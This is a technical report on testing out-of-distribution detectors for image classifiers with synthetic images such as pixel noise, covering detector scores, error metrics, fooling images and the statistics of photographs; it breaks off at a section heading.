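# Synthetic unrecognisable images as tests of out-of-distribution detection: pixel noise, pixel permutation, random blobs and Fourier phase randomisation

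## Out-of-distribution detection and the statistics of images

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of spotting inputs that belong to none of the categories a machine-learning model has learned. In image recognition the model is usually a classifier, a neural network that takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The network returns a label even for a picture of an animal missing from the list, a frame from a broken camera or random static. Researchers therefore add a detector, which computes a score for each image and rejects those that score too low.

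One way to test an out-of-distribution detector is to feed it images with no recognisable content. A few lines of code can make them, for instance by filling a square with random pixel values or shuffling the pixels of a photograph. In this report, a "generator" is a recipe of this kind, not a trained image-making model. Each generator keeps some properties of photographs and destroys others, so interpreting the results requires some knowledge of how detectors work and of the statistics of photographs.

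### Why a classifier always names a class

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $o_1, \dots, o_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{o_j}}$$

These probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so no probability is left for "none of these". The largest is always at least $1/K$, and it equals $1/K$ only when all the logits are equal, which hardly ever happens. The exponential also amplifies small differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and tripling the logits raises the top class to 95%.

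Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of classifiers' overconfidence to this exponential. They fed Gaussian noise (pixel values drawn from a bell curve) to a small network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On average, the network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%, compared with 86% on real digits that it misread. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, point out that irrelevant images are unlimited in number, so a network cannot train on all of them. This limits the seemingly obvious remedy of adding an extra class for everything else.

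An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the kind of data and the classes on which the classifier trained, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it shows none of those classes. This definition follows *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which requires that no known class appear anywhere in an OOD image, even in the background. Liang and colleagues instead define an OOD image as one drawn from a different probability distribution than the training images. If dogs are a training class, a badly blurred photograph of a dog is OOD under Liang and colleagues' definition because it comes from a different distribution, but not under the first definition because it still shows a dog.

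The stricter definition matters in practice. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of an image in a popular OOD test set that shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. "Pole" is an ImageNet class, so a network that confidently identifies the pole is penalised even though it is correct. Random static avoids this problem because it is OOD under either definition.

### Thresholds and error rates

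A detector consists of a score $S(x)$ for each image $x$ and a threshold $\tau$. It accepts the image as ID if $S(x) \geq \tau$ and rejects it as OOD otherwise. Some papers reverse the sign of the score, but in this report a high score always means ID.

Researchers usually set the threshold using only ID images, choosing the value at which the detector accepts 95% of them. FPR95, the false positive rate at that threshold, is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts, so lower is better. ("Positive" means ID in this literature.) Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the threshold on the top-class probability was 38% for two quite different ImageNet classifiers. With either classifier, the detector accepts any image that is assigned a probability of at least 38% for some class.

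Take an invented case with 100 ID photographs and 100 noise images, where the score happens to take only three values.

| Score | ID photographs | Noise images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 82 |

A threshold of 0.6 accepts 95 of the 100 photographs, as required. It also accepts 4 + 14 = 18 of the 100 noise images, so FPR95 is 18%. In total, the detector misclassifies 23 of the 200 images, 5 photographs and 18 noise images.

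AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counting half. The table contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. The photograph scores higher in 8,770 of them and ties in 1,040, so the AUROC is (8,770 + 520) / 10,000, or 92.9%. Random guessing would give 50% and a perfect detector 100%.

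A detector can look tolerable by AUROC and still do very badly by FPR95. Liang and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, against Gaussian noise, using the top-class probability as the score. AUROC was 84.3%, but FPR95 was 99.2%. Nearly all the noise must have scored below most of the photographs but above the least confident 5%, which set the threshold. FPR95 matters more to anyone who plans to use a detector at that threshold. Neither measure depends on how often OOD images turn up in use, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with that proportion.

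### Five detector scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability the classifier gives its top class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k p_k$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline. In their MNIST experiment, it detected Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 90%, which is better than the classifier's 91% confidence on noise would suggest. A detector can work despite such high confidence if scores for noise differ from scores for digits. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and still describe the baseline as hard to beat. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many newer methods did not consistently improve on it.

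MSP does throw information away. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, although the network responded far more strongly. The energy score keeps the overall height of the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{o_k}$$

This quantity is high when at least one class has a large logit; it is 12.4 for the larger logits and 2.4 for the smaller ones. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines energy as minus this quantity and shows a pair of images on which the difference matters. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, gave a top probability of 1.0 to one of its own test images and 0.99 to a photographed house number. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD test sets, energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, though on a set of textures its AUROC was lower than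 that of MSP (85.2% against 88.5%).

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks how probable an input is under the training data. That claim needs some caution, and the evidence for the score comes mainly from measurements. Adding the same number to every logit of an image changes its energy but not the training loss, so the loss alone does not fix the energy at any particular level.

Other detectors go one step further back, to the features: the vector $h$ of numbers that the network computes just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the features of the training images in each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$, and estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, for the scatter around those means. The Mahalanobis score is

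$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c \,(h - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, with the distance in each direction scaled by how much the training features usually vary in that direction. Suppose the features vary independently along two axes, with a standard deviation of 10 on the first and 0.1 on the second. A deviation of 1 then adds 0.01 to the squared distance on the first axis and 100 on the second, so a small shift in a direction where the features vary little can be enough for the detector to reject an image.

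Two versions of this method share a name. The plain version, described above, uses only the last features, and it is the one Bitterwolf and colleagues evaluate. Lee and colleagues' full version also perturbs each input slightly and combines scores from several layers of the network. With house numbers as the OOD images, the plain version rejected 54.5% of them at the 95% threshold, and the full version rejected 96.4%. Detection with Gram matrices, which record products between a layer's channels, also uses several layers.

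Virtual-logit matching (ViM), from Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combines features and logits. The reasoning starts from a loss of information: a network that reduces, say, 2,048 features to 1,000 logits ignores some directions of the feature vector altogether, and an odd image may be odd in just those directions. Wang and colleagues shift the origin of the feature space so that the last layer has no constant term, then find the subspace in which the training features mostly lie. Whatever part of an image's features sticks out of that subspace is the residual, $r$. They scale its length by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that on training images it matches the largest logit on average, and treat the result as the logit of an extra OOD class. The softmax probability of that class is their score. Up to a transformation that leaves the ranking of images unchanged, and with the sign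 reversed so that high means ID, this comes to

$$S_{\text{ViM}} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{o_k} - \alpha \lVert r \rVert$$

That is the energy score minus a penalty for features unlike any combination common in training.

The last of the five is cosine similarity to the class means:

$$S_{\cos} = \max_c \frac{\mu_c^{\top} h}{\lVert \mu_c \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert}$$

It measures how closely the direction of the feature vector agrees with that of the best-matching class mean, whatever the vector's length. (Bitterwolf and colleagues print the formula without $\lVert h \rVert$ in the denominator, but they describe the score as a cosine similarity, which requires it.)

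These scores measure whether the network's responses to an image resemble its responses to training images, without checking whether the image contains an object. An unfamiliar colour or texture can change those responses, just as an unfamiliar object can. It therefore matters exactly how a synthetic image differs from a photograph.

### What photographs have in common

Low-level statistics are properties of an image that a program can measure without recognising what the image shows. The simplest is the single-pixel histogram, which counts how often each brightness value occurs anywhere in the image. Another is the correlation between colour channels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and in photographs the three tend to rise and fall together, since a shadow darkens all of them at once. Drawing random values separately for each channel produces scattered pixels of saturated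 colour, a pattern that cameras seldom record.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are also strongly correlated. Most of them show the same surface under the same light, so the value of one is a good guess at the value of the next. Engineers had an early commercial reason to care about this, because a predictable signal needs less bandwidth. In *Statistics of Television Signals*, E. R. Kretzmer (1952) measured the correlation in television pictures and found that it was high between adjacent points and weakened with distance. The same redundancy means that a photograph can be compressed into a small file, but static cannot.

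The power spectrum describes this regularity in another way. Any image is a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own direction, spacing and strength. Broad stripes have a low spatial frequency and make up gradual changes, such as a sky that pales towards the horizon. The finest stripes alternate from pixel to pixel. The power spectrum measures how much of the image's variation lies at each frequency. It contains the same information as the correlations between pixels at every distance, so a generator that preserves one preserves the other. If different pixels are uncorrelated, the spectrum is flat on average.

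David Field (1987), in *Relations between the Statistics of Natural Images and the Response Properties of Cortical Cells*, found that power in photographs falls roughly as one over the frequency squared, so a wave with stripes half as wide carries about a quarter of the power. But there are more distinct waves at high frequencies, and the two effects cancel, so the band from 10 to 20 cycles per image holds about as much total power as the band from 20 to 40. A photograph therefore has similar contrast at coarse and fine scales. This rule describes an average, and Tolhurst, Tadmor and Chao (1992), in *Amplitude Spectra of Natural Images*, found that the steepness of the fall differs from picture to picture.

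The power spectrum does not record phase, which is the position of each wave in the image. Edges depend on phase, as a single row of pixels shows. Suppose the row is the sum of a wave of strength 1, another three times as fine with strength 1/3, another five times as fine with strength 1/5, and so on. If the waves all cross zero at the same point and in the same direction, their sum jumps there from dark to light, which is an edge. Shifting each wave sideways by a random amount replaces the edge with irregular ripples but leaves the power spectrum unchanged. Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, combined the phases of one photograph with the wave strengths of another, and the result looked like the photograph that had supplied the phases.

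Edges are a form of higher-order structure, the statistical term for patterns that involve more than two pixels at a time. Photographs contain a lot of this structure, including long smooth stretches, abrupt boundaries, and boundaries that continue in a line and close around a shape. Pairwise correlations do not capture it, and recognising an object depends heavily on it.

The generators differ in how many of these image statistics they preserve. Pixel noise draws every value independently, so neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated and the spectrum is flat on average. Pixel permutation shuffles the pixels of a real photograph, which keeps every colour but destroys the arrangement. Random blobs and smoothed noise are made by blurring random pixels, which restores the correlation between neighbours without adding any object. Fourier phase randomisation keeps the strength of every wave in a photograph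 but scrambles the waves' positions, which preserves the power spectrum and removes the edges.

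## Why classifiers are tested on images that show nothing

Researchers found the first meaningless images that fooled modern image classifiers by searching for them. Two years later, Hendrycks and Gimpel put random noise into a detection benchmark. Images found by search support different conclusions about a classifier than random noise does.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, hoped to produce recognisable pictures of the classes a network was trained to identify. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which alters images at random and keeps the alterations that raise a score, in this case the probability that a trained classifier gave to a chosen class. The algorithm stored the best image so far for every class, so a single run could search for images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. It found images that people could not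 recognise but that the classifier assigned to a class with a probability above 99%. Nguyen and colleagues called these "fooling images".

One version of the search started from static, with a random value for every pixel, and then changed individual values. Against a classifier for handwritten digits, it took fewer than 50 generations to reach a probability of 99.99% for each of the ten digits, and the images still looked like static. The search was less successful on ImageNet, where the median probability across classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image that scored at least 99%.

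Another version evolved a small mathematical function that computes a colour from each pixel's position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. The median probability on ImageNet reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of these patterns contained some feature of the target class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Erasing some of the repeated elements often lowered the probability slightly, which Nguyen and colleagues took as a sign that the network relied more on local features than on an object's overall structure.

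Their explanation is based on how a classifier divides up the space of possible images. Training teaches it to draw boundaries between classes, and every image falls on one side or another. The region it labels "baseball" can be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy. An image in this region that is far from any boundary can get a high probability even if it looks nothing like a baseball.

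Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding a class of fooling images, retraining the network and running the search again. On digits, this did not help even after 15 rounds. On ImageNet, the median probability fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the fooling class. People had bred these pictures with the same kind of function, and the network had learned to detect the generator's style whether or not a picture showed anything.

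Hendrycks and Gimpel then made noise a routine part of evaluation by using both Gaussian noise and photographs of scenes as OOD images for two CIFAR classifiers. The CIFAR-10 classifier separated noise from its own test images slightly better than it separated scenes (AUROC 97% against 95%). The CIFAR-100 classifier did slightly worse on noise than on scenes (88% against 91%), and its average top-class probability was 77% on noise and 56% on scenes. Noise can therefore be harder to detect than unfamiliar photographs, even though a person would reject it at a glance.

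### Searching for an image and drawing one blindly

A fooling image proves that a bad input exists, but it is little evidence of how common such inputs are, because the search may have passed over an enormous number of harmless images to find it. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, there are $256^{784}$ possible greyscale images.

The generators covered in this report produce images without using the classifier. If a detector wrongly accepts 40% of 1,000 such images, it will accept about 40% of the next 1,000 made the same way. Such a failure is better evidence of how the system ordinarily behaves on unfamiliar input than one found by searching for images that fool it.

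Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured both kinds of failure on the same networks. Half of their drawn noise images began as random pixel values and half as training images with shuffled pixels. They blurred all of these images and stretched the contrast. For the searched images, they adjusted such noise to raise the classifier's top probability, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adjusted images still looked like noise. The table gives the average top-class probability for ordinarily trained networks, and FPR95 with MSP as the score. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

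| Network's training data | Own test images | Drawn noise | Searched noise | FPR95, drawn noise | FPR95, searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 32.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% | 92.8% | 100.0% |

The search succeeded against all four networks, so its results do not distinguish between them. The networks did differ on randomly drawn noise, almost all of which the MNIST network rejected and the CIFAR-100 network accepted.

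The MNIST row also shows that a detector can reject almost every randomly drawn noise image and still accept every one that an attacker has adjusted. Nguyen and colleagues worried about such attacks, for example on a security camera that relies on face recognition. Testing with randomly drawn images does not show whether a detector can resist them.

The failure rate on randomly drawn images also depends on the recipe and the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was about twice as confident on Gaussian noise as Hein and colleagues' was on blurred noise. On Hendrycks and Gimpel's network, switching from Gaussian to uniform noise, which draws every value in a range with equal probability, lowered the average confidence from 91% to 83% and raised AUROC from 90% to 99%.

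### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein and colleagues are better known for a theorem about ReLU networks. Many image classifiers apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function $\max(0, t)$, after each layer. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The theorem shows that, under a mild condition, multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network assign some class a probability close to 1.

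The argument begins with the fact that each unit in the network is either on, passing its value through, or off, returning zero. As long as no unit switches, every step is a weighted sum plus a constant, and a chain of such steps is again a weighted sum plus a constant. The logit of class $k$ is then

$$o_k(x) = v_k^{\top} x + a_k$$

where the weights $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ depend only on which units are on. The space of inputs therefore splits into a finite number of regions, and the network is linear, up to the constants, inside each of them. Convolutions, average pooling and max pooling fit the same description.

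Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $t$ moves it in a straight line away from the all-zero input. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The moving input therefore can't return to a region it has left, because the region would then contain two points of the line but not a point between them. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some value of $t$ the input stays in one region.

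Inside that last region, the gap between the logits of class $k$ and a rival class $l$ is

$$o_k(tx) - o_l(tx) = t\,(v_k - v_l)^{\top} x + (a_k - a_l)$$

The first term grows in proportion to $t$ and the second stays fixed. If no two classes have identical weights in the region (this is the theorem's condition), then for almost every input one class has the largest $v_k^{\top} x$, and its lead over every other class grows without limit. Its softmax probability is

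$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-(o_k - o_l)}}$$

and this tends to 1 as all the gaps grow.

A two-class example shows how fast confidence grows with the input's scale. Suppose the input already lies in its last region, the constants are zero and the logits differ by 0.2. The leading class gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or 55%. Multiplying the input by 10 raises the gap to 2 and the probability to 88%. Multiplying the original input by 50 raises the gap to 10 and the probability to over 99.99%. The input contains no more evidence for the class than before, since only its scale has changed.

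Constants can only delay this. If they put the rival class ahead by 5, the gap at a factor of 50 falls from 10 to 5, and the probability is still 99.3%. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, also only delays the outcome until the factor is larger.

Some detectors can still work when the theorem applies. The features $h$ just before the logits are also linear in $t$ inside the last region, and they must keep changing for the gap between logits to grow. Their distance from every class mean therefore grows too, so the Mahalanobis score falls without limit while MSP climbs to 1. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network behaves differently from a ReLU network. It computes its logits from the input's closeness to stored training examples, and it gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is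 far from all those examples.

### Pixel values are bounded

The theorem relies on scaling an input up by a large factor, but images leave little room for this because pixel values are limited to the range 0 to 1 (or, equivalently, 0 to 255). An image whose brightest value is 0.5 can be scaled by at most a factor of 2 and remain valid, and one that already contains a value of 1 cannot be scaled up at all. Random static almost always contains values close to 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, so it does not imply high confidence on a noise image.

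*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* adds that arbitrarily high confidence is impossible on bounded inputs. This is correct but not very reassuring, because a network's maximum confidence over all valid images must be below 100% but could still be 99.9999%.

Hein and colleagues checked how often scaled noise still receives high confidence when its pixel values are kept within the valid range. They multiplied uniform noise images by the smallest factor that brought the network to 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, so they clipped them by replacing every value above 1 with 1. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence.

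With a factor of 8.1, clipping turns every original value above about 0.12, or 88% of the values, into 1, leaving a nearly white picture with scattered darker or coloured specks. These images are valid, but they were found by a search over a single adjustable number. Clipping also moves the input off the straight line on which the proof depends. The experiment therefore shows that images with very high confidence lie close to those made by a simple recipe, but it is weaker evidence about unmodified static.

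The theorem shows that nothing in the design of a ReLU network forces its confidence down on inputs far from the training data. The theorem does not determine how confident a particular network will be on a particular kind of noise, so that has to be measured. All four networks in the table are ReLU networks that meet the theorem's assumptions, but their average confidence on drawn noise ranges from 46% to 83%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks were also confident on noise, although the proof does not cover them because they used a smooth function called GELU in place of ReLU.

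### What meaningless images offer a tester

The best practical argument for synthetic images is that the tester can be certain they contain no known class. Photographs used for the same tests often contain one. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes in 400 random images from each of several ImageNet OOD test sets. They found such objects in 59.5% of the sample from Places, a set of photographed environments chosen because their categories were supposedly absent from ImageNet. The share was 57.0% for a set of plant, animal and fungus species and 25.6% for a set of textures. Even in the cleanest set, photographs of plants, 2.5% of the sampled images contained such objects.

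Some of this contamination comes from overlapping categories. Places, for example, includes "hayfield", and "hay" is an ImageNet class. The rest comes from objects that happen to appear in an image, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky. Filtering by category name removes only the overlapping categories.

Contamination changes the results a great deal. A perfect detector, set to accept 95% of images with a known class, would reject all others. If the known objects in Places are as easy to identify as those in ImageNet, this detector would accept 0.95 × 59.5%, or about 57%, of the Places sample. Its measured FPR95 would then be about 57%, even though every image it accepted was ID.

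Penalising a classifier for recognising a known object can also make it score below a weaker one. In a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, a strong classifier lost credit for recognising oranges in the background, while a weaker one gained credit for guessing "squirrel monkey" with low confidence. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from the species set, FPR95 improved by 25.6% with MSP and by 33.2% with the Mahalanobis score, so the contamination had also made the difference between the two methods look smaller than it was.

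Photographs can also make a clean test set but, unlike static, they have to be checked first. Bitterwolf and colleagues built one, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images for all 1,000 classes. This took a lot of expert labour, including research into which seals count as sea lions. Someone would have to repeat the work for a classifier with a different list of classes.

Some synthetic images are less safe as tests, though, because they can resemble a real class. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a benchmark built on photographs from an industrial sorting machine, includes images with swapped colour channels among its synthetic OOD types. An almond with its red and blue values exchanged is still plainly an almond, and Krumpl and colleagues report that these images are closer to the ID classes in the network's feature space than most other synthetic types. Patterns can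 also resemble something by accident. ImageNet has classes that are nearly pure texture, such as "honeycomb" and "bubble", and Nguyen and colleagues noticed that some of their evolved patterns looked like a chain-link fence or a strawberry once the viewer knew the label.

An unlimited supply of synthetic images makes a measured rate more precise, but this is a smaller advantage than it sounds. If a detector's true FPR95 on some type of image is 10%, a test with 400 images will typically miss that figure by about 1.5 percentage points, and a test with 92, the average size of a NINCO class, by about 3. Ten thousand synthetic images are easy to generate and reduce the typical error to 0.3 points. But more images from one recipe give no information about any other recipe. They also don't help set the threshold, which depends on the ID images. Krumpl and colleagues argue that industry should set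 it to accept 99% of good items, because rejecting 5% is usually too wasteful. Setting that threshold reliably takes a large number of real photographs.

Synthetic images allow more control over image statistics than photographs do. Photographs of scenes differ from photographs of objects in colour, composition, sharpness and file compression all at once, so a difference in scores has many possible causes. A generator can change one property and hold most others fixed. If a detector accepts a set of photographs but rejects the same photographs with their pixels shuffled, the arrangement of the pixels must be responsible. However, a recipe that produces an unusual statistic gives the detector an easy cue, which it may use without being sensitive to missing content.

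### The objection that nobody deploys a classifier on noise

A sceptic could accept these advantages and still doubt that the tests matter in practice. A wildlife camera photographs animals and a sorting machine images almonds, so the difficult OOD inputs are other animals and other nuts. A detector that fails only on pixel noise might work perfectly well in these settings.

Classifiers are tested on images that show nothing partly because, as Liang and colleagues note, there is often very little control over what a network receives after deployment. Krumpl and colleagues, who work with a maker of inspection equipment, list sensor failure, corrupted data and poor lighting alongside new objects as ordinary sources of unexpected input. They generated 25 types of synthetic image to test for weaknesses related to camera failure, data corruption and transmission errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues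 single out plain black, white and grey images, which a camera may produce if it breaks or if something covers the lens.

The other part of the reason for these tests does not depend on deployment. Hein and colleagues call low confidence far from the training data a minimal requirement for any classifier. If a detector accepts an image with no object, edges or surface, its score is responding to something other than the presence of a known class, and its success on photographs should be re-examined. This is the reasoning behind Bitterwolf and colleagues' "unit tests", which a detector passes or fails. A pass is weak evidence, since rejecting static does not show that a detector can tell a bagel from a doughnut, so they exclude these tests from their average scores.

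Real faults are a good reason to test classifiers on some types of synthetic image but a poor reason to test them on others. The comparison below is based on how cameras and image files work, though a collection of recorded failures would be a better guide.

| Synthetic image | Closest real fault | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | Covered lens, overexposure, dead sensor | Almost none |
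| Pixel noise | Sensor noise in near darkness, random data read as pixels | Real sensor noise is mostly dark and lies over a faint scene, and camera software smooths it |
| Random blobs | Severe defocus, a smeared or fogged lens | A defocused photograph keeps the colours and rough layout of the scene |
| Pixel permutation | None at the level of single pixels | Faulty hardware tends to displace whole rows or blocks |
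| Phase randomisation | None | No common fault moves every wave in an image and preserves its strength |

Even pixel noise is a rarer fault than it seems, because most cameras store and send compressed files. A damaged compressed file usually decodes into displaced blocks, smears of false colour or a flat grey area, and neighbouring pixels are still alike. A tester mainly concerned with hardware failure would learn more from flat colours, missing rows and damaged files than from the recipes in the last two rows of the table. Pixel permutation and phase randomisation are useful because they separate one image statistic from another, and testers should justify using them for that reason.

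## Uniform, Gaussian and binary pixel noise

Pixel noise is the simplest synthetic test image. A program fills an image with random numbers, drawing a separate one for the red, green and blue value of every pixel. The common recipes differ only in the distribution those numbers come from. On a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), they are:

- **Uniform noise:** every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
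- **Gaussian noise:** values come from a bell curve centred on 0.5 with standard deviation $\sigma$. The program clips the results, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.
- **Binary noise**, also called Rademacher noise: each value is either 0 or 1, with equal chance.

Uniform noise looks like coloured television static. Binary noise looks harsher because each pixel can only be black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow.

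### What the recipes have in common

Because the program draws every value separately, neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated on average, and so are the three colour channels.

Independence also makes the expected power spectrum flat. Take one colour channel with $N$ pixels, values $x_n$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The strength and phase of the wave with frequency $f$ come from the sum

$$F(f) = \sum_{n} x_n \, e^{-2\pi i f \cdot n}$$

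where $n$ runs over the pixel positions. Squaring its size gives one term for every pair of pixels. On average, the terms for two different pixels cancel at every frequency except zero (which records only the mean brightness), and each pixel paired with itself contributes $\sigma^2$. The expected power is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,|F(f)|^2 = N\sigma^2$$

whatever the frequency. A single noise image is flat only roughly, since the power of an individual wave typically misses this average by about as much as the average itself. The phases are random too. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and a sum of so many independent terms is about equally likely to have any phase, so the waves almost never line up into an edge.

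Pixel noise has a flat spectrum, so most of its power is in fine detail. About three quarters of the variation in a noise image is at frequencies too high for an image of half the width and height to represent.

When all values are independent, the distribution of a single value determines every other property of the image. Uniform, Gaussian and binary noise therefore differ only in their histograms, and differences in contrast or file size follow from that.

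### Contrast and information

Uniform noise has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.289. Neighbouring values differ by 1/3 on average, because two random points cut the range from 0 to 1 into three pieces of equal average length. Binary noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Neighbouring values are equal half the time and differ by 1 the other half, so the mean difference is 1/2. Without clipping, neighbouring values in Gaussian noise differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or about $1.13\sigma$.

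File size behaves differently from contrast. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, which takes 8 bits, or one byte. Uniform noise uses all the levels about equally often, so no lossless compression can bring the average file much below 150,528 bytes. A binary value carries only one bit, so the minimum is 18,816 bytes, an eighth as much. (A program that knew the random-number generator and its starting value could rebuild either image from a few bytes, but image formats cannot exploit this.)

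The table gives the calculated figures for these two recipes and for three versions of Gaussian noise.

| Noise | Standard deviation after clipping | Mean neighbour difference | Share of values clipped or set to 0 or 1 | Minimum size at 224 by 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.289 | 0.333 | about 0% | 150,528 bytes |
| Binary | 0.500 | 0.500 | 100% | 18,816 bytes |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.430 | 0.475 | 62% | about 87,000 bytes |
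| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.359 | 0.412 | 32% | about 125,000 bytes |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.056 | about 0% | about 108,000 bytes |

Binary noise has the highest contrast in the table and the smallest minimum size. A detector that responds to contrast could therefore rank these images very differently from one that responds to compressibility.

### One name for different images

The last three rows of the table are all types of "Gaussian noise", but their images look different. Liang and colleagues use a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation (σ) of 1, then clip the values to the range from 0 to 1. About 31% of the values fall below 0 and another 31% above 1, so clipping sets about 62% of them to exactly 0 or 1. The result is closer to binary noise than to uniform noise in both contrast and mean neighbour difference.

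Bitterwolf and colleagues choose σ at random for each image from seven settings between 0.05 and 0.5. At 0.05, 95% of pixel values lie between 0.40 and 0.60, and the image is almost plain grey with a faint coloured grain. Three of the seven settings are 0.1 or lower, and even the noise at 0.5 has less contrast than Liang and colleagues' noise. A detector could therefore reject all of Liang and colleagues' images and still accept the low-contrast ones, for instance if it tends to accept nearly plain grey images.

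Some papers specify their noise less fully. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe their images as "random normal noise" and "random uniform noise", without giving a mean, a standard deviation or a clipping rule. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, say that their Gaussian noise comes from "a uniform distribution with unit variance". This is probably a slip, since they cite Liang and colleagues as their precedent. A uniform distribution with unit variance, centred on 0.5 and clipped to [0, 1], would put 71% of the values at 0 or 1.

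The scale of the noise also matters. Many networks take standardised inputs instead of pixel values between 0 and 1. The software subtracts each colour channel's mean over the training images and divides by its standard deviation. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) standardises CIFAR images this way but keeps SVHN's house numbers between 0 and 1. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019) accordingly uses two kinds of binary noise. Its "Rademacher" images, for CIFAR, take the values −1 and 1, and its "Bernoulli" version is for inputs between 0 and 1.

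The two versions of binary noise differ in contrast if the values −1 and 1 go straight into a network that expects standardised inputs. If a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, as is roughly true of CIFAR-10, standardising turns pixel values of 0 and 1 into −2 and 2. The values −1 and 1 correspond to pixel values of 0.25 and 0.75, so this noise has half the contrast and contains no black or fully saturated pixels. Likewise, Gaussian noise with unit variance on the standardised scale has a σ of 0.25 on the pixel scale, a quarter of the σ that Liang and colleagues use before clipping.

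"Each pixel is random" is also ambiguous for colour images, because it can mean three independent draws per pixel or one draw shared by all three channels. A shared draw gives black-and-white static, in which the channels are perfectly correlated and the minimum file size is a third of the figure in the table. Liang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by specifying that they draw "each RGB value of every pixel".

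The type of noise can affect results. In one CIFAR-10 comparison in the Gram-matrix paper, a baseline detector scored 85.6 out of 100 on Gaussian noise but 52.4 on Rademacher noise.

### Averaging turns noise grey

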